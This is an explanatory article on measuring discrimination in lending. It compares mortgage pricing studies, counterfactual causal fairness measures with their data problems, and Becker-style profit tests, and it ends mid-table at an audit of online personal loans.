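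Lenders can still earn more on loans at the high-rate end of the same schedule. They sell most of these loans to investors, who pay more for a higher interest rate. A loan with a rate 30 to 40 basis points above the benchmark sold for about 5.5% more than its face value. The borrower received about 2 percentage points of that as a credit, and the lender kept the other 3.5 for its costs and profit. Lenders kept more as the rate rose, so they earned about $130 more on a typical loan to a Black borrower than on one to a similar White borrower, even though they offered both the same prices.

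Bhutta and Hizmo cannot rule out steering, in which a loan officer encourages some customers to choose the higher rate. They think steering is unlikely because the gaps are small and because Asian borrowers, also a minority, had the lowest rates and paid the most points. That is only indirect evidence, since a loan officer could steer one minority and not another.

Their results also cast doubt on measuring price by counting "high-cost" loans, those whose annual percentage rate (APR) exceeds a reporting threshold, as many earlier studies did. The APR combines interest with upfront costs, but it spreads those costs over the full 30 years, and most borrowers leave a loan much sooner. Many lenders also omit from it the credits they pay to borrowers. In Bhutta and Hizmo's data for 2014, Black borrowers were 3.7 percentage points more likely than similar White borrowers to have a high-cost loan.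 A difference of 3.6 basis points in the chosen rate was enough to produce that gap, because so many loans were close to the threshold.

### Whether borrowers saw the same menu

Zhang and Willen accept that borrowers may have different preferences, but they show that comparing points at a given interest rate cannot establish that lenders offered them the same menus. The result can reverse if the researcher instead compares interest rates at given points.

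A small invented example shows how. Each group has 100 borrowers, and only two rates and two levels of points occur.

| Rate and points | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, no points | 20 | 10 |
| 4%, one point | 60 | 30 |
| 4.25%, no points | 15 | 45 |
| 4.25%, one point | 5 | 15 |

In each group, three-quarters of borrowers at 4% paid a point, as did a quarter of those at 4.25%, so there is no disparity among borrowers with the same rate. But among borrowers who paid one point, group A's average rate was 4.02% and group B's was 4.08%. Among those who paid none, the averages were 4.11% and 4.20%, so group B had higher rates for the same points. Zhang and Willen found this contradiction in real FHA loans from 2018 and 2019. Black and White borrowers with the same rate had paid similar points, but Black borrowers had higher rates than White borrowers who had paid the same points.

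They instead ask whether any set of shared menus could have produced both groups' choices. They try to pair each minority borrower with a White borrower who could plausibly have chosen from the same menu. In the example, 20 borrowers in group A got the best deal available, 4% without paying a point. Nobody with that option would sensibly have paid a point for 4% or accepted 4.25%, so these 20 can pair only with the ten borrowers in group B who got the same deal. At least ten pairs therefore cannot have shared a menu, so differences in preferences cannot explain the data.

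Zhang and Willen matched borrowers by lender, county, month, and bands of loan size, credit score and loan-to-value ratio. This gave them 6,398 Black–White pairs and 14,758 Hispanic–White pairs with conforming loans, which are conventional loans that meet Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's standards. Black borrowers with conforming loans paid 4.8 basis points more in interest and slightly more in points, so the trade-off between rate and points that Bhutta and Hizmo had found in FHA loans could not explain the higher rate.

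The matching test found that 2.69% of Black borrowers' choices, and 1.60% of Hispanic borrowers', could not have come from the menus that White borrowers saw. Zhang and Willen also estimated that, on average, Black borrowers would have accepted a rate at least 1.7 basis points higher in exchange for White borrowers' menus, and Hispanic borrowers a rate at least 1.5 basis points higher. On a typical loan in the sample, 1.7 basis points come to about $40 a year. A few borrowers may have faced much larger differences than the average. If the whole amount fell on the 2.69% of Black borrowers whose choices had no match, each of them faced a disadvantage of about 62 basis points.

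For FHA loans, they found no difference between the menus of Black and White borrowers and only weak evidence of one for Hispanic borrowers. This agrees with Bhutta and Hizmo's conclusion, but it does not prove that the menus were equal. The method treats menus as equal unless the data rule that out, so it can miss real differences.

The disparities were clearest among borrowers with large down payments, whose loans were no more than 80% of the property's value. In this group, Black and Hispanic borrowers would have accepted rates at least 5 to 7 basis points higher to get White borrowers' menus. Credit risk is an especially weak explanation here because these borrowers are among the safest. Zhang and Willen think lenders more readily give discounts to creditworthy White customers who negotiate. Their data do not record negotiations, so they inferred this by ruling out other explanations.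 The gap was just as large among lenders that are not banks, so discounts for existing bank customers could not be the cause. It also persisted when they compared loans on which the loan officer earned similar pay.

Zhang and Willen compared pairs of borrowers who got similar conforming loans from the same lender on the same day but at different prices. In 51% of these pairs, one borrower did better on rate and points together. A lender's published prices are therefore a poor guide to what its customers pay.

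### Gaps that remained in 2020

Popick, an economist at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, studied the whole price of a mortgage. He jointly estimated four equations, one each for the interest rate, discount points, lender credits and other loan costs. Each equation included the other three components, so that a borrower who paid more points for a lower rate would not appear to have received a better deal. He also adjusted for covariates such as credit score, income and loan-to-value ratio, and for state, month and lender type.

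In conventional home-purchase loans, Black borrowers paid 13.1 basis points more than White borrowers before adjustment for covariates and 6.1 more after it, so the covariates explained about half of the gap. For Hispanic borrowers, adjustment widened the gap from 2.7 to 6.4 basis points. In FHA home-purchase loans, adjustment reduced the gap between Black and White borrowers from 11.8 basis points to about 2.

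Popick then converted all four components into a single extra cost on a $200,000 loan.

| Type of loan | Black borrowers | Hispanic borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional purchase | $1,583 | $1,725 |
| FHA purchase | $541 | $26 |
| Conventional refinancing, no cash taken out | $1,211 | $394 |
| Conventional refinancing, cash taken out | $1,909 | $549 |

The dollar amounts are rough. Popick assumes that everyone keeps the loan for 30 years, which overstates the cost for the many who sell or refinance earlier. But he discounts the extra interest as if the borrower paid it all at the end of the loan, which understates the cost. His equations use one average trade-off between the components for each type of loan, so the menu problem applies to them too.

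Popick warns against treating the remaining gaps as proof of discrimination. The data omit employment history, past bankruptcies and each lender's own rules. He also chose not to compare customers of the same lender, because doing so might hide differences in how lenders use their discretion. His estimates therefore include the effect of any tendency among minority borrowers to use more expensive lenders.

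Estimates of the gap in interest rates for home-purchase loans vary with the choice of controls, even when they all adjust for credit score and loan-to-value ratio.

| Study | Loans | Other main controls | Black gap | Hispanic gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhutta and Hizmo | FHA, 2014–15 | Lender, county, week, income | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Lewis-Faupel and Tenev | Conventional, 2018–19 | Debt-to-income ratio | 0.4 | 9.6 |
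| Lewis-Faupel and Tenev | Conventional, 2018–19 | Debt-to-income ratio, lender | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Zhang and Willen | Conforming, 2018–19 | Lender, county, month, loan size | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Popick | Conventional, 2020 | State, month, points, fees, lender type | 6.1 | 6.4 |

All the gaps are smaller than 10 basis points, or a tenth of a percentage point. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev's near-zero figure for Black borrowers best supports the view that covariates explain everything. But they did not adjust for location or date, and Zhang and Willen found a gap several times larger when comparing borrowers who had used the same lender in the same county and month. The samples also differ, so location and timing may not fully explain the difference between the two estimates.

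The studies also disagree about which borrowers pay the extra. In Popick's data for conventional purchase loans, the Black gap was 8.9 basis points for borrowers with credit scores from the low 660s to 700 and 4.8 for those above 740. The Hispanic gap narrowed in a similar way. Popick describes this pattern as consistent with Zhang and Willen's results, but their clearest evidence of unequal menus was among the more creditworthy borrowers. The gap should be widest among weaker borrowers, as Popick found, if lenders were pricing some unrecorded risk, but widest among stronger borrowers if lenders were giving selective discounts to their best customers.

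### Loan size and shopping

Some differences in loan terms arise because borrowers ask for different terms. In the Brazilian microfinance study described earlier, women requested smaller loans than men, which accounted for most of the raw gap in loan size. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev found that US mortgage applications cluster just below loan-to-value ratios of 80% and 95%, which suggests that many applicants choose their down payment to meet lenders' thresholds.

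Studies that hold the loan-to-value ratio fixed face a difficulty, because a borrower may choose the down payment and the number of points together. Someone with $40,000 can put all of it towards the down payment or use some of it to buy a lower rate. To check whether such choices explained their result, Zhang and Willen looked only at borrowers with a ratio of exactly 80%, who probably had less freedom to adjust it. The disadvantage for Black and Hispanic borrowers was still about 6 basis points.

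Another explanation is that some borrowers compare more offers, which can save them a lot. Bhutta and Hizmo looked at FHA loans with no discount points and the smallest permitted down payment, and adjusted for credit score, location and date. The rate at the 90th percentile was still 45 basis points above the rate at the 10th, a difference of about $900 a year on $200,000. Popick cites a 2013 survey in which 77% of mortgage borrowers had applied to only one lender. If White borrowers shop around more, they could get better terms from lenders that treat every customer alike. They could also get better terms from the same lender by showing it a rival's offer.

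None of the mortgage datasets records how many lenders a borrower approached, so this explanation remains largely untested in them. Shopping depends partly on how lenders respond, since a borrower who receives fewer replies has fewer offers to compare. Popick also cites an experiment in which mortgage lenders were less likely to answer initial inquiries from minority applicants, and gave them less detail when they did answer.

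### Credit outside the mortgage market

In Italy, the usual explanations did not fully account for the gap between men and women. Alesina, Lotti and Mistrulli (2009), in *Do Women Pay More for Credit?*, studied overdrafts held by very small firms and self-employed people. According to *Do Italian credit markets discriminate against women?*, Alesina's summary on VoxEU, the data covered more than a million overdraft facilities at 150,000 firms between 2004 and 2006. Firms run by women paid 0.3% more than firms run by men.

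The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of business, the borrower's characteristics and the structure of the local credit market. They found no evidence that women were riskier borrowers. Women's shorter credit histories did not explain the gap, and neither did their choice of bank, because the same bank charged men and women different rates. In the US mortgage data, by contrast, the choice of lender explained much of the Hispanic gap. Discount points cannot explain the gap between men and women either, since they are a feature of mortgages. Default risk does not seem to explain it, though women may still have differed in something the banks knew and the researchers did not, such as how hard they bargained.

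A regulator accepted the explanation based on covariates in the case of the Apple Card, which was issued by Goldman Sachs. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar differences. The New York State Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. In March 2021 it reported finding no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women, but it criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency.

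The department attributed the differences between spouses to their individual credit records, including credit scores, debts and missed payments. A bank assesses each applicant's own record, though many of the people who complained had assumed that a couple with shared finances would receive the same limit. Someone who has mainly used a spouse's accounts may have little credit history of their own. The bank can therefore satisfy conditional parity and still give a woman a small fraction of the credit it gives her husband, even though she shares his income and assets.

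## The view that terms are the lender's decisions and need a causal test

Conditional parity compares borrowers with matching records, so it takes the records as given. Majumdar and colleagues argue that the lender controls the loan terms, so an analyst should ask what terms it would have set had the same person belonged to another group. Because terms can affect repayment, the analyst should also ask whether the borrower would have repaid on those terms. Both questions concern loans that nobody made, so answering them requires a causal model.

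### A first attempt with German Credit

Kanubala and colleagues tried the idea in 2024 on the 1,000 loans in the German Credit dataset. They assumed that each quantity is a weighted sum of its causes plus a remainder particular to the applicant, as in the earlier example of the woman who earns $45,000. Write Z(s, x) for the terms that one applicant would receive with group s and covariates x, and X(s) for the covariates she would have in group s. If s′ is the other group, the total difference in her terms is

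Z(s′, X(s′)) − Z(s, X(s)).

They split it into the direct and indirect parts introduced earlier:

- direct: Z(s′, X(s′)) − Z(s, X(s′))
- indirect: Z(s, X(s′)) − Z(s, X(s)).

According to their model, women would have received loans 20% larger and 10% longer if the bank had treated them as men. About three-quarters of the difference in amount was a direct effect of gender, compared with about two-fifths of the difference in duration.

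The larger loans were also harder to repay. On men's terms, women's odds of repaying (the chance of repaying divided by the chance of defaulting) would have fallen by 9%. Seventy per cent of the borrowers in the dataset repaid, and a 9% fall in the odds would turn a 70% chance into about 68%. Men's odds would have risen by 10% on women's terms. This isn't separate evidence, because in a linear model switching men to women's terms is the reverse of switching women to men's, and 1/0.91 is about 1.10. Kanubala and colleagues conclude that the bank's treatment of men looked preferential but made them more likely to default.

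### Total and direct disparity

The later paper drops the assumption of straight-line relationships and covers three more datasets. Its measures apply only to people who received a positive decision. For a borrower with group s, covariates x, terms z and outcome y, total and direct treatment disparity are

TTD = E[Z(s′, X(s′)) − z]

DTD = E[Z(s′, x) − z],

where E is an average over borrowers in group s. A positive TTD in loan amount for women means that they would have received more as men.

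The 2024 and 2026 definitions of the direct part differ slightly in which covariates they use when they switch the applicant's group. The 2024 definition uses the covariates she would have had in the other group, and the 2026 definition uses her actual ones. The two give the same answer in a linear model but can differ in other models. Suppose a bank lends women half their income and men 60% of theirs, and a woman who earns $45,000 would have earned $53,000 as a man. Her loan is $22,500 and would have been $31,800, a total difference of $9,300. The 2026 definition puts the direct part at $4,500 (60% of $45,000, minus $22,500). The 2024 definition puts it at $5,300, because it applies the extra ten percentage points to the higher income.

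Majumdar and colleagues liken DTD to disparate treatment, since both concern the use of group membership itself. They consider DTD generally inappropriate in lending, though sometimes acceptable in healthcare. They compare a TTD of zero to demographic parity, because the terms then do not depend on the group, directly or indirectly. DTD is also close to the measure in the previous section, since a lender that satisfies conditional parity has an average DTD of zero if the covariates are complete. The causal approach also includes differences that pass through covariates and the effect of the terms on repayment.

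### Effects on the outcome

Two more measures give the share of borrowers whose outcome would change if they received the counterfactual terms:

TTD-E = P[Y(s, x, Z(s′, X(s′))) ≠ y]

DTD-E = P[Y(s, x, Z(s′, x)) ≠ y].

Here Y(s, x, z) is the outcome for a borrower with group s, covariates x and terms z. Only the terms change, and the borrower's group and covariates stay as they are. For the woman in the earlier example, TTD-E concerns whether she would repay $27,500, her loan as a man, on her actual income of $45,000. DTD-E concerns whether she would repay $23,500, the loan she would have received as a man with that income.

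The researchers calculate these shares separately for people who defaulted and people who repaid, because a change of outcome is better for the first group and worse for the second.

The outcome measures matter because Majumdar and colleagues do not treat every disparity as unfair. Equalized odds allows approval rates to differ when repayment rates do, and they extend that reasoning to terms. A difference in terms may be justified if it helps borrowers repay, but it may be discriminatory if it does not, especially if the borrower would have done better on the other group's terms.

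### From a loan record to a counterfactual

The researchers estimate the measures with a causal normalizing flow. A normalizing flow is a neural network that converts each record into a set of independent random numbers and can run in reverse to recover the record. The causal version is also restricted to a given causal order, so a borrower's terms can depend on her group and covariates but not on whether she later repays. The analyst must supply the order of the four blocks (group, covariates, terms and outcome) but doesn't have to specify how, say, salary affects savings.

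For one woman, the calculation resembles the earlier example, with the network in place of the equations.

1. Train the network on the loan records.
2. Run her record through it to obtain her unobserved factors, which correspond to u and v in the example.
3. Change her group to male, keep her unobserved factors and run the network in reverse. It produces new covariates and new terms. The new terms minus her actual terms are her contribution to TTD.
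4. For DTD, change her group in the same way but hold her covariates at their actual values, then recompute the terms.
5. Go back to her actual record, replace her terms with those from step 3 or step 4, and recompute the outcome.

Step 4 was new, because the existing method handled one change at a time and DTD needs two. The researchers checked the whole procedure on simulated loans, for which they knew the correct answers. In one simulation, the true gap in loan size was 1.95 in total and 2.00 directly, on the simulation's own scale. The network estimated the total gap accurately, at 1.91, but understated the direct gap by almost a fifth, at 1.62, even though it had the right causal order and no missing variables.

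### Disparities with and without equalized odds

The four datasets are 2017 Home Mortgage Disclosure Act records from New York and from Texas, loans by the consumer lender Home Credit, and German Credit. Majumdar and colleagues first measured disparities among all the loans in the test data. They then trained a classifier to satisfy equalized odds and measured the disparities again among only the loans it would grant.

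The table shows how women's terms would change if lenders treated them as men. The definitions use averages, but the reported dollar, rupee and mark figures are medians, so the total and direct columns may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Term | TTD, all loans | TTD, equalized odds | DTD, all loans | DTD, equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, amount | +$30,000 | +$28,000 | +$7,000 | +$7,000 |
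| Texas, amount | +$19,000 | +$21,000 | +$3,000 | +$3,000 |
| Home Credit, amount (rupees) | +7,834 | +8,607 | −797 | −973 |
| Home Credit, instalment (rupees) | +1,005 | +1,032 | +708 | +694 |
| German Credit, amount (marks) | +272 | +190 | +133 | +117 |
| German Credit, duration (months) | +1.15 | +0.94 | +0.42 | +0.36 |

The paper's text gives the New York figure under equalized odds as $27,000, although its table has $28,000.

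The equalized-odds classifier did not remove the total gap in loan amount in any dataset. The gap shrank by about 7% in New York and 30% in German Credit, but grew by about 10% in both Texas and Home Credit. The results for men treated as women were nearly the same size in the opposite direction. In New York, for example, men's loans would have been $30,000 smaller across all loans and $28,000 smaller under equalized odds.

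Covariates account for most of the mortgage gap. The direct part is about a quarter of the total in New York and a sixth in Texas. It is larger in German Credit, at about half of the gap in loan amount when women are treated as men and four-fifths when men are treated as women.

The Home Credit results are harder to interpret because the total and direct gaps in loan amount have opposite signs. If the lender had treated a woman as a man with the same record, she would have received a slightly smaller loan but paid a larger instalment. That could mean a higher interest rate or a shorter loan, but the dataset records neither. The covariates include the price of the goods the borrower was buying. Two people who finance the same purchase will usually borrow similar amounts, so the small direct gap in loan size is unsurprising. If women chose cheaper goods, most of the total gap would reflect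 what they bought.

### Larger loans as a possible harm

In the mortgage data, Majumdar and colleagues found that women accepted approved loans about as often as men did. Larger loans would not have made women less likely to accept, so the researchers use the other two datasets to test whether repayment could justify the lenders' more cautious terms.

The next table shows the effect on repayment of giving each gender the terms it would have received as the other (TTD-E).

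| Borrowers and terms | Defaulters who would repay, all loans | Same, equalized odds | Repayers who would default, all loans | Same, equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Credit, women on men's terms | 0.22% | 0.18% | 0.25% | 0.13% |
| Home Credit, men on women's terms | 2.46% | 3.08% | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| German Credit, women on men's terms | 4.25% | 0.00% | 2.70% | 3.64% |
| German Credit, men on women's terms | 12.33% | 9.10% | 0.97% | 0.81% |

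Majumdar and colleagues conclude that women received less favourable terms than men and that repayment did not justify the difference. They also conclude that men's apparently better terms may have harmed them, since some men who defaulted would have repaid a smaller or shorter loan. They propose giving men the terms they would have received as women, and use these terms to build repaired datasets and risk scores.

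The German Credit percentages are based on very few people. They match a test set of 400 loans in which 73 men and 47 women defaulted. If that was the test set, 12.33% is nine men, and the 9.10% who would have repaid under the equalized-odds classifier is two men out of 22. Among women, two defaulters would have repaid on men's terms and two repayers would have defaulted, leaving the total number of defaults unchanged. Among men, nine defaulters would have repaid and two repayers would have defaulted. The evidence that larger loans harmed men in this dataset is therefore a net reduction of seven defaults, as estimated by the model.

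The two complaints also call for opposite remedies. The lender should offer women more if they received too little, or offer men less if they received more than they could repay. Majumdar and colleagues choose the second because they judge fairness by repayment. A borrower who needed the full amount to buy a van for her business might prefer the larger loan even at a slightly higher risk of default, and a measure based on repayment alone does not count that preference.

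### Why the classifier could not close the gap

The comparison between all loans and those granted under equalized odds is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the classifier only selects among existing loans. It doesn't change the terms the original lender set or the counterfactual terms the network estimated for each borrower.

Suppose four women would have received $10,000, $20,000, $40,000 and $50,000 more if they had been men. The median gap is $30,000. If a classifier rejects the fourth woman, the median falls to $20,000, but the other three women's loans are unchanged. If it rejects the first woman instead, the median rises to $40,000. The changes in Texas and New York likewise came from selecting different borrowers, not from any change in how lenders behaved.

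A gap of zero would therefore have been a coincidence. The exercise uses real records to illustrate the earlier point that equalized odds does not constrain loan terms. It cannot show how a lender would set terms after adopting equalized odds. To learn that, researchers would need to observe a lender that changed its approval rule and then wrote new contracts.

In the mortgage data, the classifier predicts agreement on a loan rather than repayment. Y = 1 means the lender approved the loan and the applicant accepted it, and Y = 0 means the two did not reach agreement on an approved loan. Equalized odds therefore equalizes errors in predicting who will take up an offer. An applicant might accept a $300,000 mortgage as readily as a $270,000 one and still be more likely to default on it, so the finding that larger loans would not reduce agreement does not address default, the lender's main worry.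 Majumdar and colleagues added the datasets with repayment records for this reason. But the largest disparities they report come from the mortgage data, where they could not check them against repayment.

### Amounts requested and amounts granted

The causal graph treats the loan amount as the lender's decision. Whether that is accurate depends on which amount was recorded. The CFPB (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau), the US agency that publishes the mortgage data, defines the field as the amount of the loan "or the amount applied for". For a completed loan, the figure is the sum lent. Under a later guide, Utah's Credit Unions' *Data Collection Guide* (2023), lenders report the approved amount for approved loans that the applicant turned down and the amount first requested for denied applications. The guide follows newer rules than those in force in 2017, so it is only indirect evidence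 about the data that Majumdar and colleagues used.

The recorded amounts are therefore mostly amounts granted, as the causal graph requires. But the file has only one field for the amount, so it doesn't record both the amount requested and the amount granted. If a woman borrowed $200,000, the file doesn't show whether she asked for $200,000 or the lender reduced a request for $230,000.

Differences in what borrowers request can affect both measures even when the lender treats no one differently. If women ask for smaller loans than men with the same recorded covariates, the difference appears in DTD, through the direct arrow from group to terms. If women ask for less because they earn less, it appears in TTD. Agier and Szafarz could compare the loans requested with the loans granted at VivaCred, but no one can make that comparison with the 2017 mortgage data.

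Majumdar and colleagues also list preapproval status as a decision within the bank's authority. In the CFPB's field list for the 2017 file, the values for this field are "Preapproval was requested" and its opposite, so it records something the applicant did. This does not directly affect the reported gaps in loan amount, but it shows how easily covariates and terms can be confused, and the whole approach depends on telling them apart.

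### Missing covariates in the mortgage data

The 2017 data omit several of the main reasons one mortgage is larger than another. The New York Fed's summary of the older reporting rules lists the applicant's income, race, ethnicity and sex but no credit score. The three covariates that Lewis-Faupel and Tenev used to explain interest rate gaps entered the data only in 2018.

Without the loan-to-value ratio or the price of the home, an analyst cannot tell whether a smaller loan reflects a lender's caution or a buyer's choice of a cheaper home. Two people with the same income who buy homes for $250,000 and $300,000 will usually need different mortgages, and the network's estimate of how lenders responded to them will include that difference.

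The researchers also removed the information about co-applicants. A couple may borrow more than a single person, and if couples who apply together tend to name the man first, the loans recorded as men's will include more loans to couples. Part of the gap between men's and women's loans would then come from couples borrowing more.

An omitted covariate affects the two measures differently. Suppose gender affects credit scores, which in turn affect loan amounts, and the data leave out credit scores. The total effect of gender stays the same, but the part that runs through credit scores is counted in DTD. The $7,000 direct gap in New York could therefore be too high an estimate of how lenders responded to gender itself. It could also be too low if women had better credit scores than men with similar incomes but still received smaller loans.

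None of the four datasets includes the interest rate, as Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge. The causal approach has therefore not yet produced an estimate for interest rates, the term that most of the mortgage studies examined.

### Sex in German Credit

A more basic problem with the German Credit results is that the dataset does not reliably record which borrowers were women. It combines sex and marital status in a single variable. An old code list hosted by the University of Iowa defines code A92 as "female : divorced/separated/married", and researchers have long used such labels to sort borrowers by sex.

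In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping traced the dataset back to German sources and found serious errors in the coding. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), the corrected version, explains that single men and women who were not single share the same code, so sex "cannot be recovered from the variable". Also, none of the female categories mentions widows.

Majumdar and colleagues used the older version and grouped its categories into male and female. Their "women" therefore include an unknown number of single men, and the reported disparity is between two groups that differ in both sex and marital status. A bank that lent less to single people of either sex could produce such a gap without considering gender. The same objection applies to the 2024 study. Majumdar and colleagues say the agreement between the two studies reinforces the validity of their results,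 but both use the same dataset, so the agreement can't rule out an error in its labels.

The loan amounts are unreliable too. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, they are the result of an unknown monotonic transformation, which kept the order of the original figures but not necessarily the distances between them. A recorded gap of 272 marks could have been a much larger or smaller actual sum. The loans date from 1973 to 1975, and whoever assembled the sample deliberately included a far higher share of defaulters than the bank had, so its averages do not describe the bank's lending.

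These problems don't affect the method, which would work the same way with a correct record of sex. But of the datasets, German Credit showed the strongest signs of direct disparity and of harm to men, and neither finding can be read as a result about gender.

### Assumptions about unrecorded factors

One of the two main assumptions behind the estimates is overlap, meaning that the data must contain enough borrowers with each relevant combination of covariates and terms. Otherwise, the network has to extrapolate to loans unlike any in its training data. Majumdar and colleagues report that the terms given to men and women overlap substantially, so the counterfactual loans are at least realistic.

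The other assumption is that there are no hidden confounders, meaning unrecorded factors that affect two or more of the quantities in the graph. The researchers argue that a lender running the analysis itself knows which facts it used to set the terms, so nothing outside its records can have influenced the terms. They accept that a lender may not know everything that affects repayment, but they think this would distort only the direct measures, DTD and DTD-E, because only those hold the covariates fixed.

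That defence is reasonable for a lender with complete files, but the researchers used public data that omit much of what lenders knew. They concede that hidden confounders can bias the results, particularly when an outside auditor applies the method.

Applicants' private knowledge causes a problem even when the lender's records are perfect. Someone who suspects she will soon lose her job may ask for a longer loan to keep the instalments down. The lender, unaware of the risk to her job, grants the request, and she defaults. Long loans then look riskier in the records than they are. This would bias both TTD-E and DTD-E, because both estimate how a change in terms affects repayment.

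TTD, like the interest rate gaps in the mortgage studies, covers only approved borrowers, so it may understate the disparity women face as applicants. Majumdar and colleagues note that most lending data have this limitation and call for records of the stage at which lenders and applicants agree on terms.

Their most practical reply is that a lender can test the estimates, because it can change the terms it offers, unlike an applicant's gender or past income. A lender that doubted the German Credit result could offer a small number of randomly chosen men the terms the model recommends and see whether fewer of them default. They also point to newer methods that try to model hidden confounders, but did not use them in this study.

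### Randomizing the applicant's gender

An experiment can measure the direct effect without a causal graph. In *Discriminatory Lending*, Brock and de Haas asked 334 Turkish loan officers to review real small-business loan applications and randomly varied whether each appeared to come from a man or a woman. The officers approved men and women at the same rate, but they were 26% more likely to require a guarantor (someone who promises to pay if the borrower does not) when the same application carried a woman's name.

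Because the applications were otherwise identical, no difference in income, credit history or amount requested can explain the result. The study is an experimental counterpart to DTD and avoids the lending datasets' three main problems: missing covariates, unknown requests and doubtful records of sex. The disparity was concentrated among young, inexperienced loan officers, which an analysis of the bank's average terms would not reveal.

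An experiment of this kind can measure less than the causal framework. It holds the application fixed, so it cannot measure the part of TTD that comes from women having lower incomes or shorter credit histories. The officers' decisions were also part of an exercise, and no borrower received a loan on the terms they chose. Brock and de Haas can therefore show that officers asked more of women, but not whether the extra guarantors affected repayment.

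## The view that fair terms earn the lender equal returns

Researchers can also judge a lender's terms by what it earned from them. If interest rates reflect only the risk of each loan, loans to men and women, or to Black and White borrowers, should be about equally profitable. If loans to one group earn more, the lender charged that group too much for its risk. For this test, an auditor needs to know who borrowed and what they paid back, but not which factors the lender considered.

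### Becker's test, from refusals to prices

The economist Gary Becker described the test in his *Nobel Lecture* (1993), where he objected to studies of US mortgages that compared refusal rates for minority and White applicants with similar incomes and credit records. He argued that a prejudiced bank accepts White applicants from whom it expects only a small profit and turns away Black applicants from whom it expects the same. The bank should therefore make more money on its loans to Black borrowers than on its loans to White borrowers, so Becker concluded that researchers should compare profits.

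The same reasoning applies to prices. The lender in the earlier example of risk-based pricing needs a 6% return and loses 60% of a loan when the borrower defaults. The table shows what the lender earns when it estimates risk correctly and when it doesn't.

| True chance of default | Lender's estimate | Interest rate | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| 6% | 6% | 10.2% | 6.0% |
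| 2% | 6% | 10.2% | 8.8% |
| 6% | 2% | 7.3% | 3.3% |

Safe and risky borrowers are equally profitable as long as the lender judges their risk correctly. If it mistakes safe borrowers for risky ones, its return rises to 8.8%, and an auditor can detect the overcharge from that figure alone.

This test can contradict a comparison of interest rates. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *What's in a Picture?*, studied Prosper, a website where people lend to one another. Lenders were 25% to 35% less likely to fund a request with a Black person in the photograph than one from a White borrower with a similar credit profile, and Black borrowers paid higher rates on average. Yet lenders earned less on loans to Black borrowers, who defaulted more often. Pope and Sydnor reason that if lenders had been prejudiced against Black borrowers, these loans should have been more profitable than loans to White borrowers,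 and that if lenders had accurately used race to predict default, they should have been as profitable as loans to White borrowers. They conclude that lenders either partly favoured Black borrowers or underestimated how much more often Black borrowers would default.

### Why default rates mislead

Default rates are easier to obtain than profits, so an auditor might compare default rates instead. But Becker's argument concerns marginal applicants, who only just qualify for a loan, while a group's default rate is an average over everyone the lender approved. A group's borrowers may therefore default less often even if the lender didn't demand more of them. Researchers call this problem inframarginality.

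Suppose a lender judges everyone's risk correctly and approves anyone whose chance of default is 10% or less.

| Chance of default | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 100 | 7.3% |
| 6% | 200 | 500 | 10.2% |
| 10% | 100 | 400 | 13.3% |

All these applicants get loans, and 3.6% of group A and 7.2% of group B default. An auditor who compared the default rates would think the lender had been more lenient with group B, although it applied the same standard to both.

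Now suppose the lender starts refusing applicants in group B who have a 10% chance of default, but still accepts applicants with the same risk in group A. Group B's default rate falls to 5.3%, which is still higher than group A's. The auditor would again conclude that the lender was lenient towards group B, even though it had refused 400 people in group B whom it would have accepted in group A.

Comparing profits avoids the first mistake. Each loan's interest rate offsets its risk, so the lender expects to earn 6% on every loan in both groups, despite their different default rates. But group B's loans still yield 6% after the lender refuses the 400 applicants, so comparing profits does not reveal the refusals either.

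Critics of Becker raised both points at the time. Tootell (1993), in *Defaults, Denials, and Discrimination in Mortgage Lending*, replied that average default rates can't be used to detect discrimination if two groups differ in creditworthiness, and that records of granted loans leave out the applicants a prejudiced lender turns away. Galster (1996), in *Comparing Loan Performance Between Races as a Test for Discrimination*, gave a hypothetical example in which stricter standards for minority applicants raised the average creditworthiness score of minority FHA borrowers from 32 to 45. They still looked riskier than White borrowers, whose average was 47.

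*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) uses data on 4.5 million stops in North Carolina to show that the same error can distort conclusions about police searches.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, illustrate the problem with a lender that approves everyone who is at least 50% likely to repay, and finds that 71% of borrowers in one group repay but only 64% in the other. They propose a more cautious rule, under which an auditor concludes that a group faces a stricter standard only if it has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate. They prove that this conclusion is correct if one group's share of applicants rises or falls steadily with risk, and they find that real lending data come close to meeting this condition. However, the rule can miss discrimination. It would not detect the 400 refusals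 in the example, because group B's borrowers still repay less often.

### An audit of 79,251 personal loans

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (earlier titled *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*), Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) applied the profit test to a large US online platform that automatically approves and prices unsecured personal loans. The platform gave the researchers the payment records of 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and every covariate its risk model used.

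US lenders generally may not collect race or gender for loans of this kind, so the platform estimated each borrower's race from surname and address, and gender from first name. These estimates are probabilities, which the researchers used as weights. For example, someone with a 70% chance of being Black has a weight of 0.7 in the calculations for Black borrowers.

Coots and colleagues combined each group's loans into a single stream of monthly payments and calculated its internal rate of return (IRR). The IRR is the yearly discount rate at which the payments' value on the date of the loans equals the amount lent.

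| Borrowers | Default rate | Average loan | Average APR | IRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.7% | $9,402 | 19.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | $8,459 | 20.3% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | $11,334 | 19.1% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 13.4% | $8,668 | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Women | 10.5% | $9,418 | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Men | 11.8% | $9,077 | 19.7% | 8.3% |

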